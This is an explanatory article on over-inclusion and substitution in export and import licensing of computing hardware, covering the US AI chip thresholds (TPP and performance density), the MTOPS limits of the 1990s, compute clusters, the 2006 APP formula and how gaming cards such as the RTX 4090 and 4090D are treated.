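# Over-inclusion and substitution under licensing controls on computing hardware

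## How does a licensing rule decide which computers and chips it covers?

Governments control trade in computing hardware mainly through licences. An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad, and an import licence is permission to bring one in. Most goods need neither. For computers and chips, a government usually requires a licence for items above a set speed or under a listed customs code. The United States has applied such a rule to its fastest artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022. In the 1990s, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, set similar limits for whole computers, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 2023, India announced an import licence requirement for laptops and servers. All of these rules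 covered some hardware that nobody wanted to restrict, and they left buyers and sellers ways to avoid them.

### From the item to the licence

Whether a US export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Exporters start with the item, because goods outside the control list seldom need a licence unless the buyer or the use is restricted. Under the rule of October 2023, Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, needed a licence for Saudi Arabia. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, expected BIS to refuse a licence for a Saudi subsidiary of the internet company Alibaba, because its parent is based in China, and to grant one for a Saudi subsidiary of the cloud firm OVHcloud, because its parent is based in France.

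The destinations covered change from rule to rule. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one for any destination if the customer was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

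Hardware that needs a licence can still be exported if the regulator approves it. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that, under a single rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval for most of the listed countries and denial for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Those chips still needed a licence, but exporters had a better chance of getting one.

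Applying for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security takes time even when the bureau is sure to grant it. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) estimated that each application takes 29.4 minutes to submit and that one set of changes would add 375 applications a year, or about 184 hours of work. That total is small, but it excludes the wait for a decision.

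### Two ways of naming goods

Export control lists describe goods by their technical properties. Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first character stands for the field and second for the type of item. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2009), "3" is electronics and "A" is systems, equipment and components. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and the entry for computers that contain them is 4A090, since computers belong to category 4. These entries consist mainly of technical limits. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, an applicant who wants to export a category 4 computer must also state its "Adjusted Peak Performance", a measure of speed.

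Customs codes classify goods by the kind of article they are. The Harmonized System, which the World Customs Organization maintains, assigns every traded article a six-digit number, called an HS code (or an HSN code in India), so that governments can charge duty and count trade. Heading 8471 covers "automatic data processing machines", which the notes to the system define as machines that can store a program and its data, be freely programmed by the user, do arithmetic, and run a program without human intervention. A student's laptop and a server with eight H100s both meet this definition, so a licensing rule that names heading 8471 covers both.

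Subheading 8471.30 covers portable computers of up to 10 kilograms that have a processor, a keyboard and a display, so a government that wants to license laptops can identify them fairly exactly. AI servers fall under other subheadings, which also cover office file servers and desktop computers. The six-digit codes do not classify machines by computing speed, so no choice of subheadings isolates AI servers.

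Customs codes are practical because an official can apply one by looking at the machine, whereas a chip's speed isn't visible from outside. US rules therefore require the technical classification on paper. Covington reports that from November 2023 exporters had to write 3A090 or 4A090 on the commercial invoice and, for chips, the exact sub-paragraph.

The same difficulty arises earlier, at the factory. CSET points out that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, lack the technology to read a chip's performance from a design file, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. In January 2025 BIS gave them a cruder test. A foundry had to presume that an advanced logic chip fell under the strictest part of 3A090 unless an approved or authorised designer attested to its performance figures, or the foundry or an approved packaging firm could confirm that the finished chip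 had fewer than 30 billion transistors (somewhat more, in later years, for chips without fast stacked memory). A foundry can estimate a transistor count from the chip's area and manufacturing process, without knowing what the chip is for. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome this presumption, and that designers in some countries, including Israel, faced immediate disruption unless they already had BIS's approval.

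### The two numbers in 3A090

The first number is total processing performance, or TPP, which measures speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks consists of this step. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

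A chip's performance figure is the sum over all its processing units. If different bit lengths produce different values, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the best speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. According to CSET, the calculation applies at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. A company therefore cannot get under a limit by dividing a powerful processor into several weaker ones and mounting them side by side.

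The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area used to calculate a chip's density, which according to CSET typically means dies made with processes of 16 nanometres or finer. Memory stacks beside the processor in the same package do not count. If they did, a maker could lower a chip's density by adding memory.

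The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave 3A090 its present paragraphs a and b. The limits, in the text that BIS republished in February 2025, are these:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
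| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The entry covers any chip that meets at least one row, with one exemption. Chips not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This exemption was meant mostly for gaming hardware, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 card was above the limit. The rules for chips in paragraph b are less strict. CSET notes that in 2023, exporters could ship data-centre chips in paragraph b to China after applying at least 25 days in advance, while those in paragraph a needed a regular licence.

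Nvidia rates the server-board version of its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.5 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. Brochures also advertise twice that speed for "sparse" matrices. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the chip reaches that speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four values are zero. The rule counts only the speed for dense matrices. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP is the peak of about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

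The entry covers the H100 whatever its density, because the chip's speed is 3.3 times the limit in paragraph a.1. On a die of 800 square millimetres, a round figure close to the largest that chip factories can print in one piece, the H100's density would be 15,824 ÷ 800, or about 19.8, more than three times the 5.92 in paragraph a.2. To bring the density under 5.92 at the same speed, Nvidia would have to spread the circuits over about 2,670 square millimetres.

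The rule covers a computer if it contains a covered chip, so a server with H100s falls under 4A090. A set of extra ".z" paragraphs does the same for products that other entries on the list already describe. The data-centre exemption also carries over to computers, so a laptop with a gaming chip of TPP 3,000 is outside 4A090 because its chip is outside 3A090.

### Two kinds of error

A licensing rule uses technical thresholds or product categories as proxies for its purpose. BIS said in 2023 that it was concerned about chips that can train the most advanced AI models, with warfare applications in mind. Neither a TPP of 4,800 nor a customs heading matches that concern exactly, so any such rule makes two kinds of error. It is over-inclusive when it covers goods or buyers outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses goods or buyers that its purpose should cover.

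| | Of concern | Not of concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | the intended catch | over-inclusion |
| **Not covered** | under-inclusion | the intended free trade |

Suppose a regulator can use only total processing performance (TPP) to set a limit, and the market holds three chips: a retired data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,800, a new data-centre chip with 2,000, and a gaming card with 2,600. Only the new data-centre chip is of concern. A limit of 4,800 misses it, a limit of 1,900 covers both it and the gaming card, and a limit of 1,600 covers all three. Lowering the limit trades under-inclusion for over-inclusion, and raising it does the reverse. No limit classifies all three chips correctly, because harmless and worrying chips overlap in TPP.

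BIS faced almost this choice in 2023. CSET reads the 1,600 limit as an attempt to reach weaker data-centre chips, which a Chinese developer could buy in larger numbers, and argues that the limit alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Adding density as a second criterion reduces the overlap. If the retired chip has a die of 750 square millimetres, the new one 300 and the gaming card 380, their densities are 2.4, 6.7 and 6.8. The density limits release the retired chip but still cover the new one, and the exemption for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres releases the gaming card. This gives the intended result for all three, but applying the exemption requires a judgement about sockets and sales material, and a determined buyer can still put a gaming card into a server.

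A list of goods cannot distinguish between buyers, though the same H100 is of concern in a weapons laboratory and not in a hospital. Rules about headquarters and end use narrow this gap, and individual review of licence applications is supposed to close the rest. The best argument for a broad rule is that BIS can correct over-inclusion by granting a licence, but has no such chance to correct under-inclusion, because a chip outside the rule ships without an application. A regulator that fears missing something therefore has a standing reason to cover too much. This argument is weakened by its assumption that buyers will wait for a licence. Some will turn to substitution, lawfully or not, by using another product, supplier, place or method that the rule does not cover.

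### Why products gather just below a line

A chip with a TPP of 4,799 does practically the same work as one with 4,800, but if its density is low enough, it falls in the milder paragraph b while the faster chip falls in paragraph a. A seller with a chip just above the line can therefore recover a whole market by slightly reducing its performance, and buyers can make up the difference by ordering a few more chips.

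How much a seller must give up to avoid the controls depends on how the rule combines its tests. The first version of 3A090, in October 2022, covered only chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 or more and a data rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so a chip below either threshold was exempt. Nvidia kept the speed, cut the data rate, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe these as basically identical to the restricted originals apart from the slower links and, in the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. BIS judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to CSET, and a year later it dropped the data-rate condition. The current entry covers any data-centre chip that meets the conditions in at least one row of its table.

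The density limits make it hard for a fast data-centre chip to avoid paragraph b. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more avoids it only if its density is below 1.6, which takes over 1,500 square millimetres of logic, nearly twice what fits on one very large die. In practice, a single-die chip must therefore stay just under 2,400. Nvidia's H20, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list as the fastest chip it could export under the 2025 limits, is almost exactly at that ceiling. They put the best US chip at 23.6 times the speed of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200, whose peak matches the H100's, and those ratios imply a TPP of about 2,370 for the H20. To stay outside paragraph b.2 at that speed, a chip also needs a density below 3.2, and so more than 740 square millimetres of logic.

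The seller thus uses a die of nearly the largest size made to deliver about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed. The density test works in the sense that it makes the chip expensive for the computing it provides. However, neither number measures the size or speed of the memory attached to the processor, which Del Sozzo and colleagues call particularly relevant in AI. A company designing a chip to stay within the limits can therefore make its memory as large and fast as it likes.

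## Why did the computer speed limits of the 1990s keep catching ordinary machines?

The US licensing limit on computer exports was meant for supercomputers, but processors gained speed so quickly that it soon covered servers and then desktops. Successive presidents raised the limit in response. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service study, traces it from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 to 190,000 for China and Russia ten years later. In 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the speed at which a seller had needed a licence for a military buyer in China in 1996.

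### One number and four groups of countries

The limits were based on composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in MTOPS. Like TPP, CTP was a theoretical peak, so an exporter could calculate it from a machine's design before a sale.

Within one family of processors, CTP rose in step with clock speed, but the families differed widely. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, collected manufacturers' estimates for *Export Controls* (1999). They come to 2.3 MTOPS per megahertz for Intel's Pentium III, 3.0 for AMD's Athlon and 6.2 for Motorola's G4. A 400 megahertz G4 thus had a rating of 2,469 MTOPS, against 1,710 for a 733 megahertz Pentium III. Each additional processor in a machine added a little less than the first. One of Intel's 550 megahertz server chips had a rating of 1,283 MTOPS and each additional one added about 1,100, so a server with eight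 came to 8,983.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had two limits, a low one for military and weapons buyers and a higher one for everybody else. The government refused nearly all exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya. Officials assigned countries to tiers using six criteria, including their weapons programmes, the quality of their export controls and their relations with the United States.

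The limits for tier 3, in MTOPS, moved as follows. An exporter needed a licence above them.

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military and weapons buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

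*Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), added the August figure to the regulations that October. The last increase took effect in March 2002. The civilian limit had risen five times in thirty months, after three and a half years without a change.

### The Stanford study

The 1996 limits rested largely on *Building on the Basics*, a November 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart reasoned that a workable limit lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the speed below which machines are too common for any government to track, so a lower limit would burden trade without keeping the machines from anyone. The ceiling is the speed at which the military applications worth denying to others begin, so a higher limit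 would let through machines capable of running them.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Stanford team put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. The team also found that many computing tasks in US national security programmes ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 or more. This left a narrow gap between floor and ceiling, and the administration set its civilian limit at 7,000, the floor forecast for 1997. The military limit of 2,000 was well under the floor. When GAO asked why, officials could neither explain the choice nor produce documents about it.

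The limits depended on which machines counted as "uncontrollable." The Stanford study treated this as a balance between how hard a machine was to track and how much government and industry would spend on tracking it. It listed six properties that matter: computing power, ease of upgrading, physical size, the number of units sold, whether the maker sells directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. According to the study, about two years after a model goes on open sale, its first owners start replacing it and the maker loses track of the old machines.

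GAO accepted very little of this. The study assumed that some machines would leak to countries of concern and that the cost of preventing it was no longer tolerable, but it did not calculate that cost. The number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess what China or Russia could do with such computers, though the departments had asked for that; the principal author said that the government did not collect the necessary data. GAO then examined foreign suppliers itself. It found that subsidiaries of US firms dominated sales abroad and that Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls, so machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries without restrictions.

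This does not fully answer the Stanford argument, which was more about resale and upgrading than about foreign makers. The floor was a reasonable guess, but nobody had tested it, and the known cases of diversion don't support the argument. In the best-documented case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In another, a Hong Kong distributor of Sun Microsystems sold a machine without a licence to a research institute of the Chinese army. In both cases the seller broke the rules at the first sale, rather than anyone losing track of an old machine. Government agencies also told GAO they had no evidence that any country had secretly upgraded an exported computer past the limit.

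### From licences to notices

Raising the limits cut the number of computer export licences the government issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters, rather than officials, then had to judge whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian or military. GAO thought this was particularly hard in China, where the answer sometimes depended on information that only the US government had.

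Congress restored part of the burden in the defence authorisation act of November 1997. Anyone selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller had to apply for a licence. The Commerce Department also had to check every such machine on site after export.

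Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries under this system. Their average speed was 3,568 MTOPS, less than that of a server with four of Intel's 550 megahertz chips. GAO estimated that 141 of them, about 3.4 per cent, might have been going to sensitive users, because their sellers had needed a licence even though the machines were under the civilian limit. For China the share was 48 of 1,924, and for India 79 of 113. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold therefore covered about 29 machines for each one that gave officials some reason to worry. The true ratio was probably lower, because military buyers in China were hard to recognise, but the threshold still caught mostly ordinary trade.

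In 1999 consumer processors crossed the line as well. The Motorola chip in Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop rated 2,469 MTOPS at 400 megahertz, and AMD's 700 megahertz Athlon, a personal computer chip, rated 2,130. No rule barred the Power Mac from general export, but the seller's obligations that autumn depended on the buyer. Selling one with a single such chip to a military buyer in China or Russia required a licence. Civilian buyers there needed a licence only above 12,300 MTOPS, about five times the chip's speed, but the seller had to notify the Commerce Department and allow ten days for objections. Sales to Western Europe and Japan required neither a licence nor notification.

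These machines were caught because Congress had written a delay into the act for raising the notice limit. When the president raised the limits in July 1999, the civilian licence limit rose immediately, but the notice limit had to stay at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, six months after he justified the change in a report to Congress. Six months was a long time for this industry. Motorola expected to go from 2,469 MTOPS in October 1999 to 4,630 by the following July. By 2006 the wait for a new limit had fallen to 60 days.

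Computers already exported still had to be inspected. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Commerce Department official testified in January 2002 that about 700 checks were outstanding in China, including some on computers no longer fast enough to need a licence. The Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit, and a visit could confirm where a computer was but showed little about how its owner used it. Over-inclusion here burdened the U.S. government as well as the sellers, because each routine server on the list took up some of the few visits that Chinese officials allowed.

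The cost to industry seems to have been small by comparison. Only 6 per cent of US high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 countries from January 1996 to September 1997, and GAO pointed out in 1999 that the administration had offered no evidence that licensing these exports would be a significant burden.

### Limits set from product forecasts

From 1999 the administration dealt with the problem by setting each limit just above the expected speed of a machine not yet on the market. Commerce and Defense officials told GAO that the 12,300 MTOPS limit came from the expected speed of a server with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000. Intel estimated 12,251 MTOPS for that server and 6,250 for the four-processor version, which was a little under the new military limit of 6,500. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes the same method for the 28,000 MTOPS limit of August 2000. Officials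 expected eight-processor machines with speeds of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, and added a small margin.

Basing a limit on forecasts keeps it from being out of date when it takes effect, but it also means relying on people who want the limit raised. In *Export Controls*, his testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of GAO, Johnson (2000) objected that the government had relied on manufacturers' claims about their next mass-produced processors, rather than on actual sales, when it loosened the rules. The Defense Department had said that servers with four and eight processors would sell in the millions, but an industry study it had used forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor servers and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor servers for 2000. Eight-processor machines are also not very hard to keep track of. Three of the biggest sellers told GAO that a customer could not add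 a Pentium III to one without sending the chip back to the company for modification.

The method clearly failed in 2002. The White House justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by saying that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. The others planned to release theirs in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because of a lack of software and customers. Commerce officials said that they had not studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

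By 2001 the American limit had gone from too strict to too loose. That year the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. With so few applications, the limit wasn't catching many ordinary machines, and the case for more than doubling it had to rest on predictions. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so for a while over-inclusion was a problem for exporters in Japan and Europe, and American firms had the advantage.

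GAO repeatedly asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllable". The department answered in 1999 that the terms required judgement. Without a definition, an outsider could not tell whether a given limit was above the Stanford floor or only above the speed in the latest product announcement.

By July 1999, military uses no longer gave the administration a ceiling for the speed limit. Its report to Congress that month concluded that the armed forces used computers of every speed and that no limit could separate harmless machines from militarily useful ones. A second Stanford study, in 1998, listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 that ran between 20,000 and 28,000. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. Defense Department figures from 2002 showed that machines at or below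 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of its computing needs.

Such figures overstate how much speed a weapons designer must have. According to the 1998 study, an application recorded at one speed might also run on slower machines, and engineers generally use the fastest computer their budget allows. Even so, if 98 per cent of military work fits below the limit, the limit can't be protecting most of it. In the 1995 framework, a limit is useful only while widely available machines are slower than those needed for serious military work. Once mass-market servers passed 10,000 MTOPS, any limit would either catch ordinary servers or release machines that could do such work. The administration chose to release them. GAO complained that the administration never estimated the consequences, although the 1997 act required it to.

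### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Buyers could also get around the limits by building a cluster, a network of ordinary machines that each work on part of the same problem. The limits applied to each computer separately, so a laboratory could buy any number of machines below the limit and connect them itself, using free software from the internet.

By May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers knew of clusters, built entirely from readily available parts, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. That speed was two and a half times the limit the president announced six months later, and equal, by simple addition, to about twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of that summer. GAO published photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at the Nehru Centre in India, a tier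 3 country. In a December 2000 report, GAO called the whole system of controlling individual machines "ineffective".

The same report called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure, based on the views of government experts and computer companies. MTOPS did not count how fast a processor could fetch data from memory or how quickly processors could exchange results, both of which matter a great deal in scientific work. Participants at a 1997 meeting held under Defense Department auspices had already found that delivered performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The Commerce Department's advisers warned that, as a result, the rules would treat equally capable machines differently. None of the three alternative measures they examined dealt with clusters.

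Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single fast machine. Officials of the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India had the skill to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines. The State Department, however, argued in 2002 that clusters had made it impossible to control high-performance computers.

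GAO held in 2000 that clusters made the limits ineffective, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would give countries of concern machines they had had difficulty building themselves. These positions are consistent if clusters are a partial substitute, good for problems that split into independent pieces and poor for those in which the processors must keep exchanging data. In that case, a limit on single machines still restricts what a buyer can compute, though much less than one would expect from the number in the regulation.

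One proposal was to rate each computer by the fastest configuration it could ever reach, which would have closed the loophole for upgrades but put many modest servers over the limit. Another was to control the fast network equipment that connects the computers in a cluster, but much of it was cheap and available from other countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, recommended abandoning the hardware limits altogether. In January 2001 President Clinton also favoured ending them, but the 1997 act required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

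### The formula of 2006

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP. The Wassenaar states agreed on it in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes two flaws in CTP. First, CTP gave credit for operations on short numbers, which chip makers had added to cheap processors to handle sound and pictures. This overstated an ordinary machine's performance on scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It probably also explains why the G4, which had a powerful unit for such operations, rated so far above a Pentium with nearly twice its clock speed. Second, CTP did not distinguish machines built from ordinary chips from vector supercomputers, which are special-order machines whose processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. BIS considered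 the vector machines much more important for national security.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second (teraflops), and weights them by the type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × peak rate of the vector processors + 0.3 × peak rate of all other processors

The formula measures computers in weighted teraflops, multiplying peak speed by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. The 0.9 came from tests of how much of their peak speed vector machines delivered on important applications. BIS called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared over a representative range of work. The new licence limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a machine made from ordinary processors at 2.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The formula therefore allowed commodity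 hardware three times the peak speed of vector machines. It also left out short-number operations, which had inflated the ratings of desktops and pushed them towards the limit.

BIS had considered other measures, from the simplest, counting processors, to the most thorough, adding memory speed or the speed of the links between processors. It rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. Adjusted Peak Performance was easier to calculate, and a seller could work it out from industry-standard figures. But it was still a theoretical peak corrected for the average machine of each kind, so good and bad clusters got the same correction factor of 0.3.

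BIS set the limit at 0.75 partly to allow for substitution. It explained that the level took account of commodity clusters that China already had on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The limit would still cover special-order systems like those the Defense and Energy Departments bought for themselves. This followed the reasoning of the Stanford floor, but was now based on a list of actual foreign machines.

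GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials had gathered a large amount of data but had not recorded how they got from it to the new limit of 0.75, and that the ranking relied on what the computers' owners reported. The Commerce Department replied that it had compared the ranking with US test results and found them consistent. GAO also found that the government had licensed 29 computers for export to tier 3 countries since 2002, with extensive conditions attached, and that 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. Either the old limit had covered those 28 unnecessarily or the government was giving up control of machines it had thought worth watching. The president's report to Congress did not discuss these machines. The Defense Department replied that computers last three to six years, and that many of those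 already exported were obsolete or soon would be.

Some old limits survived the reform. To convert the lesser limits in the regulations, BIS found a chip whose CTP equalled the old figure, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. One limit, in the controls on states that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism, went from 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 processor of the 1980s, to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. BIS also admitted that a limit of 500 MTOPS, in a section on how it processes applications, had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit went up.

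The new measure did not stop the main limit from becoming outdated. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later BIS notice that raised the limit again. The notice followed a Wassenaar agreement of December 2009 and a presidential report that came more than a year later, in February 2011.

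## How did controls on AI chips come to cover gaming cards?

In October 2023, BIS revised its entry for AI chips, and the new version covered the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Gaming cards are circuit boards that produce the graphics in desktop computers. Nvidia had sold the RTX 4090 since October 2022, at list prices of $1,599 in the United States and 12,999 yuan in China. Like the Power Mac in 1999, it was a consumer product that had become fast enough to exceed a limit meant for other machines. This time BIS anticipated the problem and included two exceptions for gaming hardware in the same rule, but the RTX 4090 was about 10 per cent over the performance limit for the easier one.

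### Why a gaming card has a TPP at all

Graphics processors and AI processors do much the same arithmetic. The RTX 4090 contains tensor cores, which are units that multiply grids of numbers. In games they run a small neural network that sharpens a low-resolution picture, and they also determine the chip's TPP. The chip has 16,384 general-purpose cores, and for each of those its tensor cores can do eight 16-bit operations per clock cycle. Nvidia advertises a speed of 2.52 billion cycles a second, so:

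16,384 × 2.52 billion × 8 ≈ 330 trillion operations a second

TPP ≈ 330.3 × 16 ≈ 5,285

The RTX 4090 had the same TPP in October 2022, but the first version of 3A090 did not cover it because the card has no fast links to other chips. It exchanges data through an ordinary expansion slot at about 64 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. In 2023, BIS dropped the data-rate condition to cover the A800 and H800, and the change brought the RTX 4090 under the control as well.

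BIS could have lowered the data-rate limit instead. The A800 and H800 ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so a limit of 200 would have covered both without covering the RTX 4090. But it would also have left out the L40S, a data-centre card without fast links that Nvidia builds on the same silicon as the RTX 4090. Nvidia could also have slowed the links again on its next chips for China.

### What a limit of 1,600 would have caught

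On its own, the new TPP limit of 1,600 would have covered many consumer graphics cards. The RTX 4070, which had a US list price of $599, has a TPP of 1,866 by the calculation used for the RTX 4090. The limit would also have covered the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017 that Nvidia had since replaced twice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security worked on the new figures with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. The table applies the resulting limits to six Nvidia products, using the company's published core counts, clock speeds and die sizes. The last column gives the paragraph of 3A090 that each product would fall under based on its specifications alone.

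| Product | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (data centre, 2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | none |
| RTX 3090 (gaming, 2020) | 2,277 | 628 | 3.6 | b.2 |
| RTX 4070 (gaming, 2023) | 1,866 | 295 | 6.3 | a.2 |
| RTX 4080 (gaming, 2022) | 3,119 | 379 | 8.2 | a.2 |
| RTX 4090D (gaming, 2023) | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | a.2 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming, 2022) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | a.1 and a.2 |

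The density test exempts the V100, as BIS intended, because an older factory process packs fewer circuits into each square millimetre. It does not exempt current gaming cards, because Nvidia has them made with a process of the same generation as the H100's. They are therefore nearly as dense as an AI chip of the same speed would be expected to be, and a $599 card falls under the same paragraph of the rule as a data-centre accelerator. No change to the two thresholds would have fixed this.

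### The marketing test

BIS therefore also considered how a chip is sold, exempting chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, adopted the note containing this exemption for its own list of controlled goods, according to its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*.

The note releases the RTX 3090, 4070 and 4080 but not the RTX 4090, whose TPP is over the limit. Nvidia responded in December 2023 with the RTX 4090D, a version for China with the same clock speed and 14,592 cores instead of 16,384. Its TPP is 14,592 × 2.52 × 8 × 16 ÷ 1,000, or about 4,707, which is 2 per cent below the limit. A board maker that advertised a clock speed of 2.57 billion cycles a second instead of 2.52 billion would push the card over the limit, since the calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

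The RTX 4090D's 4,707 is under 4,800, but only the marketing test keeps the card outside the control. Nvidia made it from the same 609-square-millimetre die as the RTX 4090, so its density is 4,707 ÷ 609, or 7.7, above the 5.92 at which paragraph a.2 begins. A die of that speed would have to measure more than about 795 square millimetres to get below 5.92. If BIS decided that Nvidia had designed or marketed the card for data centres, the card would need the same licence for China as an H100.

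Nvidia has a good argument that it neither designed nor marketed the RTX 4090 for data centres. The licence for its GeForce driver, which the card needs to work, has forbidden most use in data centres since long before the rule. This is evidence of how Nvidia markets the card, though it does not stop anyone from putting one in a server. How the rule treats a card depends heavily on the seller's intentions, as the L40S shows. It uses the same die as the RTX 4090 with more of it enabled, for a TPP of about 5,860, and has twice the memory and a cooler suited to server racks. Nvidia sells it to data centres, so it needs a full licence for China.

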